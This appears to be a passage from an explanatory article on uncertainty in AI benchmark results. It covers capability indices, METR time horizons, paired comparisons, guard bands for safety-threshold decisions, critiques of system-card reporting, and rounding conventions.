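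How much an error in a benchmark score affects the ECI depends on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. For a model scoring about 50%, an error of 5 percentage points shifts the capability implied by ARC-AGI by about 1 ECI point and the capability implied by WeirdML by 2.5. The calculation also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight.

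In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Progress has averaged 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap represents about four months. These figures alone don't show whether the gap is larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

Epoch AI's table of models up to August 2026 gives 90% intervals for models that previously led. It lists figures to two decimal places, but whole numbers would show more clearly which differences between models the table can detect.

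| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 150 | 149 to 151 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153 | 152 to 155 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | 159 to 164 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162 | 159 to 165 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 159 to 165 | 5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 159 to 166 | 6.4 |

The last four models' scores differ by at most 1.4 points, which is too little to rank them. If the November models had independent 90% margins of 3 points each, the margin on their difference would be √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, and a gap of 5 points would just exceed it. If their margins were 4 points each, the margin on the difference would be 5.7 points, which is larger than the gap.

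The margins at 174 could well be wider than in August. The two fixed models set the size of one ECI point, so an error in that size affects scores more the further they are from those models. If the size were wrong by 10%, a score of 174 would be off by 2.4 points, but the gap of 5 would be off by only 0.5, because both models' scores would move in the same direction. Treating the errors in the two scores as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty of the gap. It is better to subtract one model's capability from the other's in each set of plausible values that the Bayesian calculation produces. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cites such direct comparisons as an advantage of the new method.

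A 5-point lead is therefore borderline, and a lead of 1 or 2 points is too small to distinguish from a tie. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied later in November, so there is no good evidence for ranking either first.

Easy benchmarks do little to distinguish models at this level. Under the formula, raising a model's ECI from 169 to 174 would raise its expected ARC-AGI score only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The formula predicts a score of 100% only for infinite capability, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. The choice of replacement affects the ECI (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). On ARC-AGI alone, 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of 178 and 99% to an ECI of 167. Scores on other benchmarks reduce this effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

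A model's ECI can also change when Epoch AI adds data, even if the model stays the same. An Epoch AI table based on 39 benchmarks gave Kimi K2 a score of 135. The table up to August 2026 gives it 141, with a 90% interval from 137 to 142. Many models' scores changed less, such as GPT-4.1's, which went from 136 to 138.

A high ECI is also weak evidence that a model can do work the benchmarks don't test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

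### METR's task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original method relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

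If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and β is 0.6, the formula gives it a 60% chance of success on 2-hour tasks and 40% on 8-hour tasks. If the evaluator knows the success rate only to within 10 percentage points, the horizon could be anywhere from 2 to 8 hours. The interval is wide because success changes slowly with task length, and it extends further above 4 hours than below because the margins are equal on a logarithmic scale.

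A shortage of long tasks stretches the upper end even more. If a model completes nearly everything in the test, its successes rule out a short horizon, but it fails too few tasks to show where its ability ends. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that leading models are becoming harder to measure. METR's November update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

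The relation between human time and difficulty isn't smooth either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that this relation is a straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat range, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon.

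The human times are uncertain as well, but METR's original analysis treated the average time of people who completed each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. By the sum-of-squares rule, the human times contribute about half as much uncertainty as all other sources combined.

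A consistent error in the human times has a much larger effect. If the times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Reporting a horizon to the minute, such as 4 h 12 min, is spuriously precise when the hours are this uncertain.

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, and none of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 shifts the trend by about five months but doesn't change the doubling time, because the ratios between horizons stay the same. The doubling time would change if the error depended on task length. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more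 skilled people, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

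## Comparing two scores, or a score with a threshold

Suppose model A answers 173 of the 198 items correctly (87.4%) and model B answers 167 (84.3%). Judging whether A is really better requires an error bar for the gap between the scores, which is a separate measurement from either score.

### Paired differences

Both models answered the same items, so an evaluator can compare them item by item.

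| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 159 | 14 |
| A wrong | 8 | 17 |

The gap comes entirely from the 22 items on which the models differ, and equals (14 − 8)/198, or 3.0 points. To find its uncertainty, the evaluator subtracts B's mark from A's on every item. The result is +1 on 14 items, −1 on 8 and 0 on the other 176. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √((22/198 − (6/198)²)/198) = 0.024

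or 2.4 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to 7.7 points. It includes zero, so this test doesn't establish that A is better.

A reader who has only the two published scores must treat them as independent. Their standard errors of 2.4 and 2.6 points then combine to 3.5, and the interval widens to between −3.8 and 9.9 points. Pairing does better because models tend to find the same items hard, and that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. For a difference, the rule for correlated inputs takes the form that Miller gives:

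SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' marks, about 0.55 in this example. Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models, and recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models. In Miller's fictional example, one model scores higher on two of three benchmarks, but the only statistically significant difference is on the third, where the other model scores higher.

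When models differ on only a few items, an exact test is safer than one based on the bell curve. NVIDIA's documentation recommends McNemar's test for checking whether a changed model has got worse. If A and B were equally good, each of the 22 items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur 29% of the time. That figure would fall below 5% only for a split of 17 to 5 or wider.

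A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. The interval above still includes a seven-point lead for A. To claim equality, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. If a method often yields significant differences in such comparisons, its error bars are too narrow.

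### Overlapping error bars

Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though many readers compare scores by checking for overlap. A's 95% interval runs from 83% to 92% and B's from 79% to 89%, but this overlap doesn't show whether the difference is significant. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the bars overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors (1.96 + 1.96), while the gap becomes significant at 2.8 (1.96 × √2). Pairing lowers this threshold further. With A and B's standard errors, the bars would overlap up to a gap of nearly 10 points, but the paired interval would exclude zero once the gap reached about 5 points.

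Bars that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference, at least between two models chosen for comparison in advance, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

Wang points out that one error bar per model cannot suit every comparison on a leaderboard. Suppose two developers have two models each, and that models from the same developer differ on 10 of the 198 items while models from different developers differ on 60. When two scores are close, the standard error of their difference is then about 1.6 points within a developer and 3.9 points across developers. Error bars sized for models from the same developer would be too short for comparisons across developers. Wang solves this by calculating the standard error for every pair.

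### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is large enough. An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Since the standard error is σ/√n, the number of items needed to detect a gap of δ is

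n = 2.8²σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the item-by-item differences. For right-or-wrong marks and small gaps, it is roughly the share of items on which the models differ, which an evaluator can estimate from an earlier test. The table uses the 11% from the example.

| True gap (points) | Items needed, paired | Items needed, pairing ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,700 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 4,800 |
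| 3 | 960 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 340 | 760 |

With 198 items, the minimum detectable difference by this standard is 6.6 points, so the test was unlikely to detect a true 3-point gap. The figures for AI judges use a factor of 1.96 instead of 2.8, so a single comparison would miss a true gap as large as those figures about half the time.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 items, but the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 items. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items is still sensible, because the example leaves out run-to-run noise.

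Repeated runs can help a comparison more than they help a single score. Wang found that once the items' shared difficulty cancels out, most of the remaining noise usually comes from randomness in the models' answers. In Miller's example, with run-to-run noise included and the variance corrected, running each of the 198 items ten times instead of once cuts the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.

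### Ranking many models

Twenty models make 190 pairs. Even if all twenty were equally good, about 5% of the pairs, nine or ten, would differ significantly by chance. If each pair had the same standard error as A and B, the top-scoring of these equally good models would on average score 3 points above the group's average and 6 above the bottom model. The top score is usually due partly to luck, so a leader's advantage tends to shrink on a new test.

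The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 190 comparisons, a gap must exceed about 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. On the 198 items, that raises the required gap from 4.6 points to 8.6. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

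How much to correct depends on the question. A developer who planned only to compare a new model with its predecessor has made one comparison and needs no correction. Someone who scans a leaderboard for the most striking gap has in effect made all 190 pairwise comparisons. A leaderboard can show the resulting uncertainty by printing a range of ranks for each model. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly below it.

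No such correction allows for changes to the test itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.1, which includes scores on a virology test from before and after a software update. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 with the old software and lost by 0.55 to 0.59 with the new. Anthropic doesn't regard the changes as meaningful, which implies that these scores are not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

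### Decision rules for a limit

Safety evaluations often compare a score with a fixed limit. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. Inspectors have long made similar decisions about mercury in waste water and the strength of drinks cans. JCGM 106, a guide published by JCGM in 2012, sets out the method.

The guide distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The space between them is a guard band. A decision rule states in writing, before the measurement, how uncertainty will affect the decision.

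Take a score of 46% with a standard uncertainty of 3 points, and a tolerance limit of 50%. If the plausible true values follow a bell curve around the score, the probability that the model is below the limit is

Φ((50 − 46)/3) = Φ(1.33) = 0.91

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. There is a 9% chance that the true value exceeds the limit. Whether the model passes depends on the decision rule.

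| Decision rule | Highest score that passes | Chance that a model with that score exceeds the limit | Result for 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance, no guard band | 50% | 50% | Pass |
| Guarded acceptance, band of 1.64u | 45.1% | 5% | Fail |
| Guarded acceptance, band of 2u | 44% | 2.3% | Fail |
| Guarded rejection, band of 2u | 56% | 97.7% | Pass |

Guarded rejection suits an authority that wants clear evidence before it penalises someone. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. They issue a ticket only for a reading of 107 km/h or more, when the probability that the driver was speeding is at least 99.9%. A safety evaluation usually calls for the opposite, because it is meant to show that a model is below the limit.

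Simple acceptance is common in industry, but the parties normally agree first on how large the uncertainty may be. One rule for verifying measuring instruments caps the expanded uncertainty at a third of the permitted error. Without a cap, simple acceptance can pass almost anything near the limit. An appendix to UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance for British laboratories, covers the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a rule, in which an organisation accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a limit of 0.25. With a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, the system would pass only if that uncertainty were at most 0.035.

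### Wrongly passing and wrongly failing

JCGM uses "consumer's risk" for the probability of passing something that should fail, and "producer's risk" for the probability of failing something that should pass. In a test for a dangerous ability, the first mistake can mean that a model is released without the safeguards it needs, and the second can cause unnecessary delay or restrictions.

A guard band that tightens the acceptance limits reduces the risk of passing a faulty item but increases the risk of rejecting a good one. In JCGM's example, a machine makes resistors of which 10% are outside the specification. The manufacturer measures each one and applies a narrow guard band. Of every 100 resistors, 84 pass, and only one of those is faulty, but 7 of the 16 that fail are good.

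A smaller uncertainty can reduce both risks. If the 3-point uncertainty came only from the choice of items and run-to-run noise, the test had about 280 items. With 1,100 items, the uncertainty would fall to 1.5 points and the acceptance limit would rise from 44% to 47%. A score of 46% would then pass, with a 0.4% chance that the true value exceeds the limit.

A benchmark with many items still needs a guard band. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, shows that a process whose true value lies exactly on the limit passes about half the time under simple acceptance, even with a very large sample. A guard band proportional to 1/√n keeps the risk of passing such a process at a chosen level. A band of 2u does the same for a benchmark when u shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

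The 9% in the worked example also assumes that the evaluator knew little about the model beforehand. If earlier models and the general trend had suggested a true value of 55%, give or take 5 points, combining that with the score of 46% would raise the chance of exceeding the limit to 26%.

An incomplete uncertainty budget causes a similar problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true uncertainty were 6 points instead of 3, the model with 46% would have a 25% chance of exceeding the limit, and the largest risk under the guard band meant to be 2u wide would be 16%.

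Guard bands also don't protect against bias, and JCGM assumes that the evaluator has already corrected for every known systematic effect. The main systematic effect in safety tests is weak elicitation, which means failing to get the model's best performance and always makes a dangerous model look safer. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* describes hacking tests on which Meta's model improved from 5% to 100%, a larger error than any reasonable guard band would cover, when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation.

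Setting an upper limit on a low failure rate takes a different calculation, because the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate near 0%. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 independent trials with no failures, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If an AI judge misses a fifth of failures, the evaluator needs 373 trials in which the judge finds none.

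### How Anthropic's system cards treat limits

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared the model's scores with several thresholds. One test used 45 hard programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 50%, or 22.5 tasks, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21.24 tasks on average, and Anthropic reported this as below the threshold without giving an uncertainty, which is simple acceptance. The second decimal is also puzzling, because the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place.

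The score is 47.2%, 2.8 points below the limit. If items and runs contribute equally to the variance of a single run, as under Wang's U-shaped curve, ten runs give a standard uncertainty of roughly 1.7 points for these 45 tasks and 5.5 points for similar tasks. The chance of exceeding 50% is then about 5% on the 45 tasks but 30% on similar ones. The second figure is more relevant, since the limit was meant to represent most tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. The result had little practical effect, though, because Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards linked to this limit.

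Another test, of research skills, had a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic set it low so that a score below it would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, while a score above it would prompt closer scrutiny. That works like a guard band, although Anthropic didn't relate its width to the uncertainty. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, and the card gives no error bar to show whether the excess of 0.0124 is more than noise. The omission matters less here because exceeding the threshold only leads to a closer look.

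On some tasks Anthropic compared the limit with the model's best trial. This is cautious, but it makes the result depend on the number of trials. A model with a 2% chance of crossing a limit on each trial has a 45% chance of crossing it at least once in 30. The result also depends on the software used to run the model. On a task to speed up computer code, the best speedup was 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic's level for 40 hours of expert work was 300 times, so only the result with the experimental scaffold passed it.

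Anthropic based its final decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five initially said that the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, or already could. After questioning those five again, Anthropic counted none of them as holding that view. It doesn't report questioning the other eleven again, and rechecking only the yes answers can only lower the count. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but acknowledged a "gray zone" in which the margin was unclear. As a precaution, it prepared the kind of risk report that its policy requires above the threshold.

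The September card for Mythos 5.1 gives uncertainty intervals for some scores but not others. Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks against a benchmark of 0.80, with no intervals in the text, but gives 95% intervals for neighbouring tests. It already applies the relevant safeguards to the model, so doubt about the 0.81 has no practical effect. Anthropic also reports a score of 161.98 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. That interval is almost 11 points wide, so both decimal places in the score are meaningless.

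### Are the limits too arbitrary for this to matter?

A critic could argue that careful statistics are wasted on a limit that is itself a guess, and a change Anthropic made to one of its limits gives this some support. In a trial where experts used a model to plan a virology procedure, Anthropic originally treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both limits, but an average of 3 would have been a warning sign under the original limit and not under the new one.

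The problem extends beyond one company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, whereas other safety-critical industries set criteria for the severity and likelihood of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more explanation of why one framework's safeguard thresholds would keep the remaining risk tolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive limits from expected harm, but acknowledges important uncertainties about cyberattacks and a lack of expert estimates for biological risks.

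JCGM accepts that choosing a limit is a business or policy decision, and treats the limit as a fixed constant once someone has chosen it. A speed limit of 100 km/h is also a judgement, but the police still need to know how accurate their radar is. If a developer has promised to act at 50%, outsiders need to know the score's uncertainty to judge whether the developer kept the promise. Otherwise a developer could repeat a noisy test until the model passed.

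This reply covers compliance with a rule, but not whether the model is safe. Suppose experts think that danger begins at about 50%, with a standard uncertainty of 10 points. Combining this with the score's uncertainty of 3 points gives √(3² + 10²) = 10.4 points, so a model scoring 46% has a 35% chance of already being dangerous. Measuring the score perfectly would lower that chance only to 34%. The critic is therefore right about safety: better evidence about the limit would help far more than extra test items, and quoting the 9% as the probability of danger would be spuriously precise.

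## Choosing the digits and wording the result

After calculating a score and its uncertainty, an evaluator has to decide how many digits of each to print and how to word the result. Laboratories have written rules for this, which apply to benchmark scores without changes.

### Rounding the uncertainty first

The uncertainty determines how many digits the score should have, so the evaluator rounds it first:

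1. Calculate the score and its uncertainty with all the digits the software provides.
2. Round the uncertainty to at most two significant digits, counting from its first non-zero digit.
3. Round the score to the same decimal place as the uncertainty.

In JCGM's example, a laboratory measures a resistance of 10.05762 ohms with a standard uncertainty of 27 milliohms, or 0.027 ohms. The uncertainty ends at the third decimal place, so the laboratory reports 10.058 ohms. JCGM also allows rounding an uncertainty up to be safe, for example from 10.47 to 11 milliohms, but advises common sense, so 28.05 should become 28, not 29.

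For 173 correct answers out of 198, the score is 87.3737…% and the expanded uncertainty (k = 2) is 4.7209… points. Rounding the uncertainty to two significant digits gives 87.4 ± 4.7. JCGM normally recommends at most two digits, so the one-digit form, 87 ± 5, is also acceptable.

One digit can be too few when the uncertainty begins with a 1. Rounding 1.4 to 1 reduces the uncertainty by 29%, whereas rounding 9.4 to 9 reduces it by only 4%. Rounding to two digits never changes the uncertainty by more than about 5%. Evaluators seldom know an uncertainty that well, so a third digit would add nothing. Accredited laboratories may report at most two digits under their international accreditation body's rules, according to *How to Round Uncertainty to 2 Significant Digits (ISO 17025)*, a guide from the consultancy isobudgets.

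### How the rules differ

NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019) always keeps two digits of the uncertainty. It offers three ways to round. Two usually give the same answer as JCGM's rule, and the third (option C) always rounds the uncertainty up. The Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, uses one or two digits depending on the size of the uncertainty. Tolonen, a physicist at a diagnostics company, gives another rule in *Significant figures* (2010), an article for medical laboratories. The table applies the four rules to the benchmark score and to a laboratory result that both NIST and Tolonen use as an example.

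| Rule | 87.374 with U = 4.721 | 285.41 with U = 33.4875 |
|---|---|---|
| JCGM, two digits | 87.4 ± 4.7 | 285 ± 33 |
| NIST, option C | 87.4 ± 4.8 | 285 ± 34 |
| PDG | 87 ± 5 | 285 ± 33 |
| Tolonen | 87 ± 4.7 | 290 ± 33 |

PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) rounds an uncertainty according to its first three digits. If they are between 100 and 354, it keeps two digits, and if they are between 355 and 949, it keeps one. From 950 to 999, it rounds up to 1000 and keeps two. So 0.827 ± 0.119 becomes 0.83 ± 0.12, but 0.827 ± 0.367 becomes 0.8 ± 0.4. This rule never changes the uncertainty by more than about 13%, so it avoids the worst cases of one-digit rounding.

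The PDG designed its rounding rule for standard uncertainties. Applied to the benchmark's standard uncertainty of 2.36 points, it gives 87.4 ± 2.4. Doubling the uncertainty to 4.72 raises its first three digits above the rule's 355 threshold, so the result becomes 87 ± 5. The score loses a decimal place even though the evidence about the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who reports expanded uncertainties should therefore use the two-digit rule.

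Tolonen rounds the result one place more coarsely than the uncertainty. This moves the laboratory result by 4.6 units, or 14% of its uncertainty, for no benefit.

When an interval is longer on one side than the other, PDG uses the shorter side to decide how many digits to keep. For example, Anthropic's score of 161.98 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has an interval from 158.20 to 169.00, which extends 3.78 points below the score and 7.02 above it. PDG's rule would round this to 162, minus 4 or plus 7, but "162 (158 to 169)" is easier to read.

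Rounding rules must also cover exact halves. Spreadsheets usually round them up, while the older laboratory rule rounds them to the nearest even digit, so 3.45 becomes 3.4 and 3.55 becomes 3.6. NIST accepts either method if the laboratory documents its choice, but prefers the even rule for data with many halves, because always rounding up raises the average. ISO's standard on writing quantities, *Quantities and units* (2022), has a mandatory annex on rounding. NIST cites the 2009 edition as a basis for its own guide.

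On a benchmark with 200 items, any odd number of correct answers gives a percentage ending in .5. For example, 173 correct answers make 86.5%, which Excel rounds to 87% and Python's built-in function rounds to 86%. Always rounding halves up to the next whole number would raise scores on that benchmark by a quarter of a percentage point on average.

### How many items a decimal needs

Without its uncertainty, "87.4%" is misleading even though all three digits are correct. Under the half-unit convention it implies a margin of 0.05 points, and the expanded uncertainty is more than 90 times as large. To find how many items would justify the decimal, an evaluator can rearrange the formula for the standard error:

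n = p(1 − p)/SE²

A standard error of 0.1 points at this score requires about 110,000 independent items (n = 0.1103/0.001²). Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many.

| Score as printed | Standard error equal to one unit of the last digit | Independent items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1 point | 1,100 |
| 87.4% | 0.1 points | 110,000 |
| 87.37% | 0.01 points | 11 million |

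This standard is lenient, because the last digit would still be off by more than one unit about a third of the time. The benchmark would need about 1.8 million items for the implied margin of 0.05 points to be a 95% interval. Even then, the 1.5 points of uncertainty from prompt wording in the earlier budget would remain.

### Rounding too early

Rounding belongs at the end of a calculation, because later steps can magnify the error it introduces. Tolonen compares two laboratory methods whose average results are 0.585912 and 0.572054, a difference of 2.4%. After rounding to 0.59 and 0.57, the difference appears to be 3.4%.

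Rounding can also distort benchmark scores and their uncertainties. Models with 170 and 169 correct answers out of 198 score 86% and 85% after rounding, so a gap of half a point looks like a whole point. Rounding a standard uncertainty of 2.36 to 2 before doubling it gives 87 ± 4 instead of 87 ± 5.

Early rounding can also change whether a result passes a limit. In another of Tolonen's examples, 10 of 21 concentrations exceed a limit of 2.50, but only 6 do after rounding to two digits, because values such as 2.54 become 2.5. If the rule had been "below 2.50" instead of "at most 2.50", rounding would have increased the number of failures.

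Tolonen recommends rounding a reading of 2003 to 2000 so that it meets a limit of 2000, because the measurement is uncertain by up to 5%. Rounding in this way handles the uncertainty with an unwritten decision rule. The same practice would turn a dangerous-capability score of 50.4% into 50% and let it pass a limit of 50%. It is safer to compare the unrounded score with the limit and allow for uncertainty with a stated guard band.

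### The case against significant figures

Many schools teach students to show uncertainty through the number of digits alone. Denker (2003), in *Uncertainty as Applied to Measurements and Calculations*, argues that this is always the wrong method because it uses one numeral to express two numbers, a value and its uncertainty.

In his example, the result is 1.234 ± 0.055. Rounding it to 1.23 without stating the uncertainty implies a margin of 0.005, one-eleventh of the actual uncertainty. Rounding it to 1.2 implies a margin of 0.05, which is about right, but moves the value by 0.034, more than half the uncertainty. Writing out the uncertainty, as in 1.234 ± 0.055, avoids both errors.

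Denker recommends keeping plenty of digits, stating the uncertainty separately, and recording raw readings exactly as they appear. For a benchmark, the raw readings are the 198 marks.

Separate error bars may also not be enough when results are correlated. Denker points out that describing the uncertainty of N results takes (N² + N)/2 numbers. A leaderboard of 20 models therefore needs 210 numbers, one for each model and one for each of the 190 pairs. JCGM asks for the correlations when one measurement produces several results. A developer can put the correlations in a data file and keep the leaderboard simple.

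Denker thinks too many digits are far better than too few. That is good advice for people who will calculate with the numbers, but other readers find numbers with extra digits harder to remember and sometimes more convincing than they should be. A report can serve both groups by keeping every digit in the data file and following the two-digit rule in the published text.

### What the plus-minus sign means

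JCGM gives four ways to write a result with its standard uncertainty, using a 100-gram mass as the example.

| Format | JCGM's mass | The benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty stated separately | 100.02147 g with u = 0.35 mg | 87.4% with u = 2.4 points |
| Uncertainty in units of the last digit | 100.02147(35) g | 87.4(24)% |
| Uncertainty in full, in brackets | 100.02147(0.00035) g | 87.4(2.4)% |
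| Plus-minus sign | (100.02147 ± 0.00035) g | (87.4 ± 2.4)% |

The first format is the best for AI evaluations, because few readers would guess that the 24 in "87.4(24)%" means 2.4 points. JCGM advises against the fourth, which uses "±", whenever possible, because people have traditionally used that sign for an interval that is very likely to contain the true value. One standard uncertainty either way covers only about 68% of a bell curve.

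JCGM prefers to reserve "±" for expanded uncertainty, stated with the coverage factor k and the approximate level of confidence. For the mass, the expanded uncertainty is ± 0.00079 g, with k = 2.26 and a level of confidence of 95%. The factor is larger than 2 because the laboratory estimated the standard uncertainty from limited data.

Physicists often ignore this advice. PDG uses "±" for 68.3% intervals, and Denker typically uses it for one standard deviation. This causes little confusion among physicists, who know the convention. AI researchers have no shared convention, so they need to say what the sign means each time they use it.

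The percent sign in "87.4 ± 4.7%" is also ambiguous, because the margin could be 4.7 percentage points or 4.7% of 87.4, which is 4.1 points. Writing "87.4% ± 4.7 points" avoids the problem.

### Standard errors and 95% intervals in charts

A similar disagreement exists over the error bars in charts of AI results. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects to the common practice of drawing them one standard error long in each direction. Readers tend to treat such a bar as almost certain to contain the true value, but these bars contain it only about 68% of the time. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals, which are about twice as long, with a label on every chart.

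When two independent scores have equal standard errors, their one-standard-error bars stop overlapping once the scores differ by 2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 16% of the time, so readers who take separated bars as proof of a difference will often be wrong. With 95% intervals, the bars stop overlapping only at a larger gap, and chance would produce one at least that large 0.6% of the time. Arawjo accepts this caution because benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability.

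The standard error is still useful to someone who wants to combine it with other uncertainties. JCGM similarly treats the standard uncertainty as suitable for general use, but recognises that commerce, regulation, and health and safety often need a wider interval. A developer can give the standard error in a table and draw the 95% interval in the chart, where people judge by eye.

Error bars can also mislead. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) on error bars drawn on top of bar charts. Readers judged values inside the coloured bar to be more likely than values equally far above its top, and treated the end of the error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. They drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the colour is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it.

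Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations in which the colour fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and to 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. With Wilson intervals, the colour for a score of 173 out of 198 would be solid from 82% to 91%, faint at 80% and 92%, and almost invisible at 78% and 93%.

### What researchers and developers report

Anand checked how much of this information appears in papers that use AI judges. A search found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, and Anand sampled 320 of them. A language model extracted the details from 312, and 227 of those compared systems using a judge.

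| Information or practice | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91% |
| States the number of items | 70% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 46% |
| Specifies the judge's version | 39% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Controls the order in which the judge sees the answers | 16% |

The caption of Anand's own table gives the number of papers as 92, but the text gives it as 227. The percentages show that 227 is correct. The printed figure for uncertainty is 45.8%, which is 104 out of 227, and no count out of 92 gives that percentage.

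Anand's abstract gives two figures for the share of papers that state whether they repeated the evaluation, 16.7% and 20.0%. Both come from a check of 30 papers, in which a person counted five such papers and the language model six. The decimals are spurious, since the 95% Wilson interval for five out of 30 runs from 7% to 34%. The larger sample gives 45 out of 227, with an interval from 15% to 25%, so "about one in five" is a fair summary. Anand regards even this as an upper bound, because the count includes papers that repeated judgments only to reverse the order of the answers.

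The abstract says that 46% to 67% of papers report any uncertainty. The lower figure comes from the 227 papers, but Anand does not explain the upper one. The person and the language model also agreed less on whether papers report uncertainty (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on repetition (0.89).

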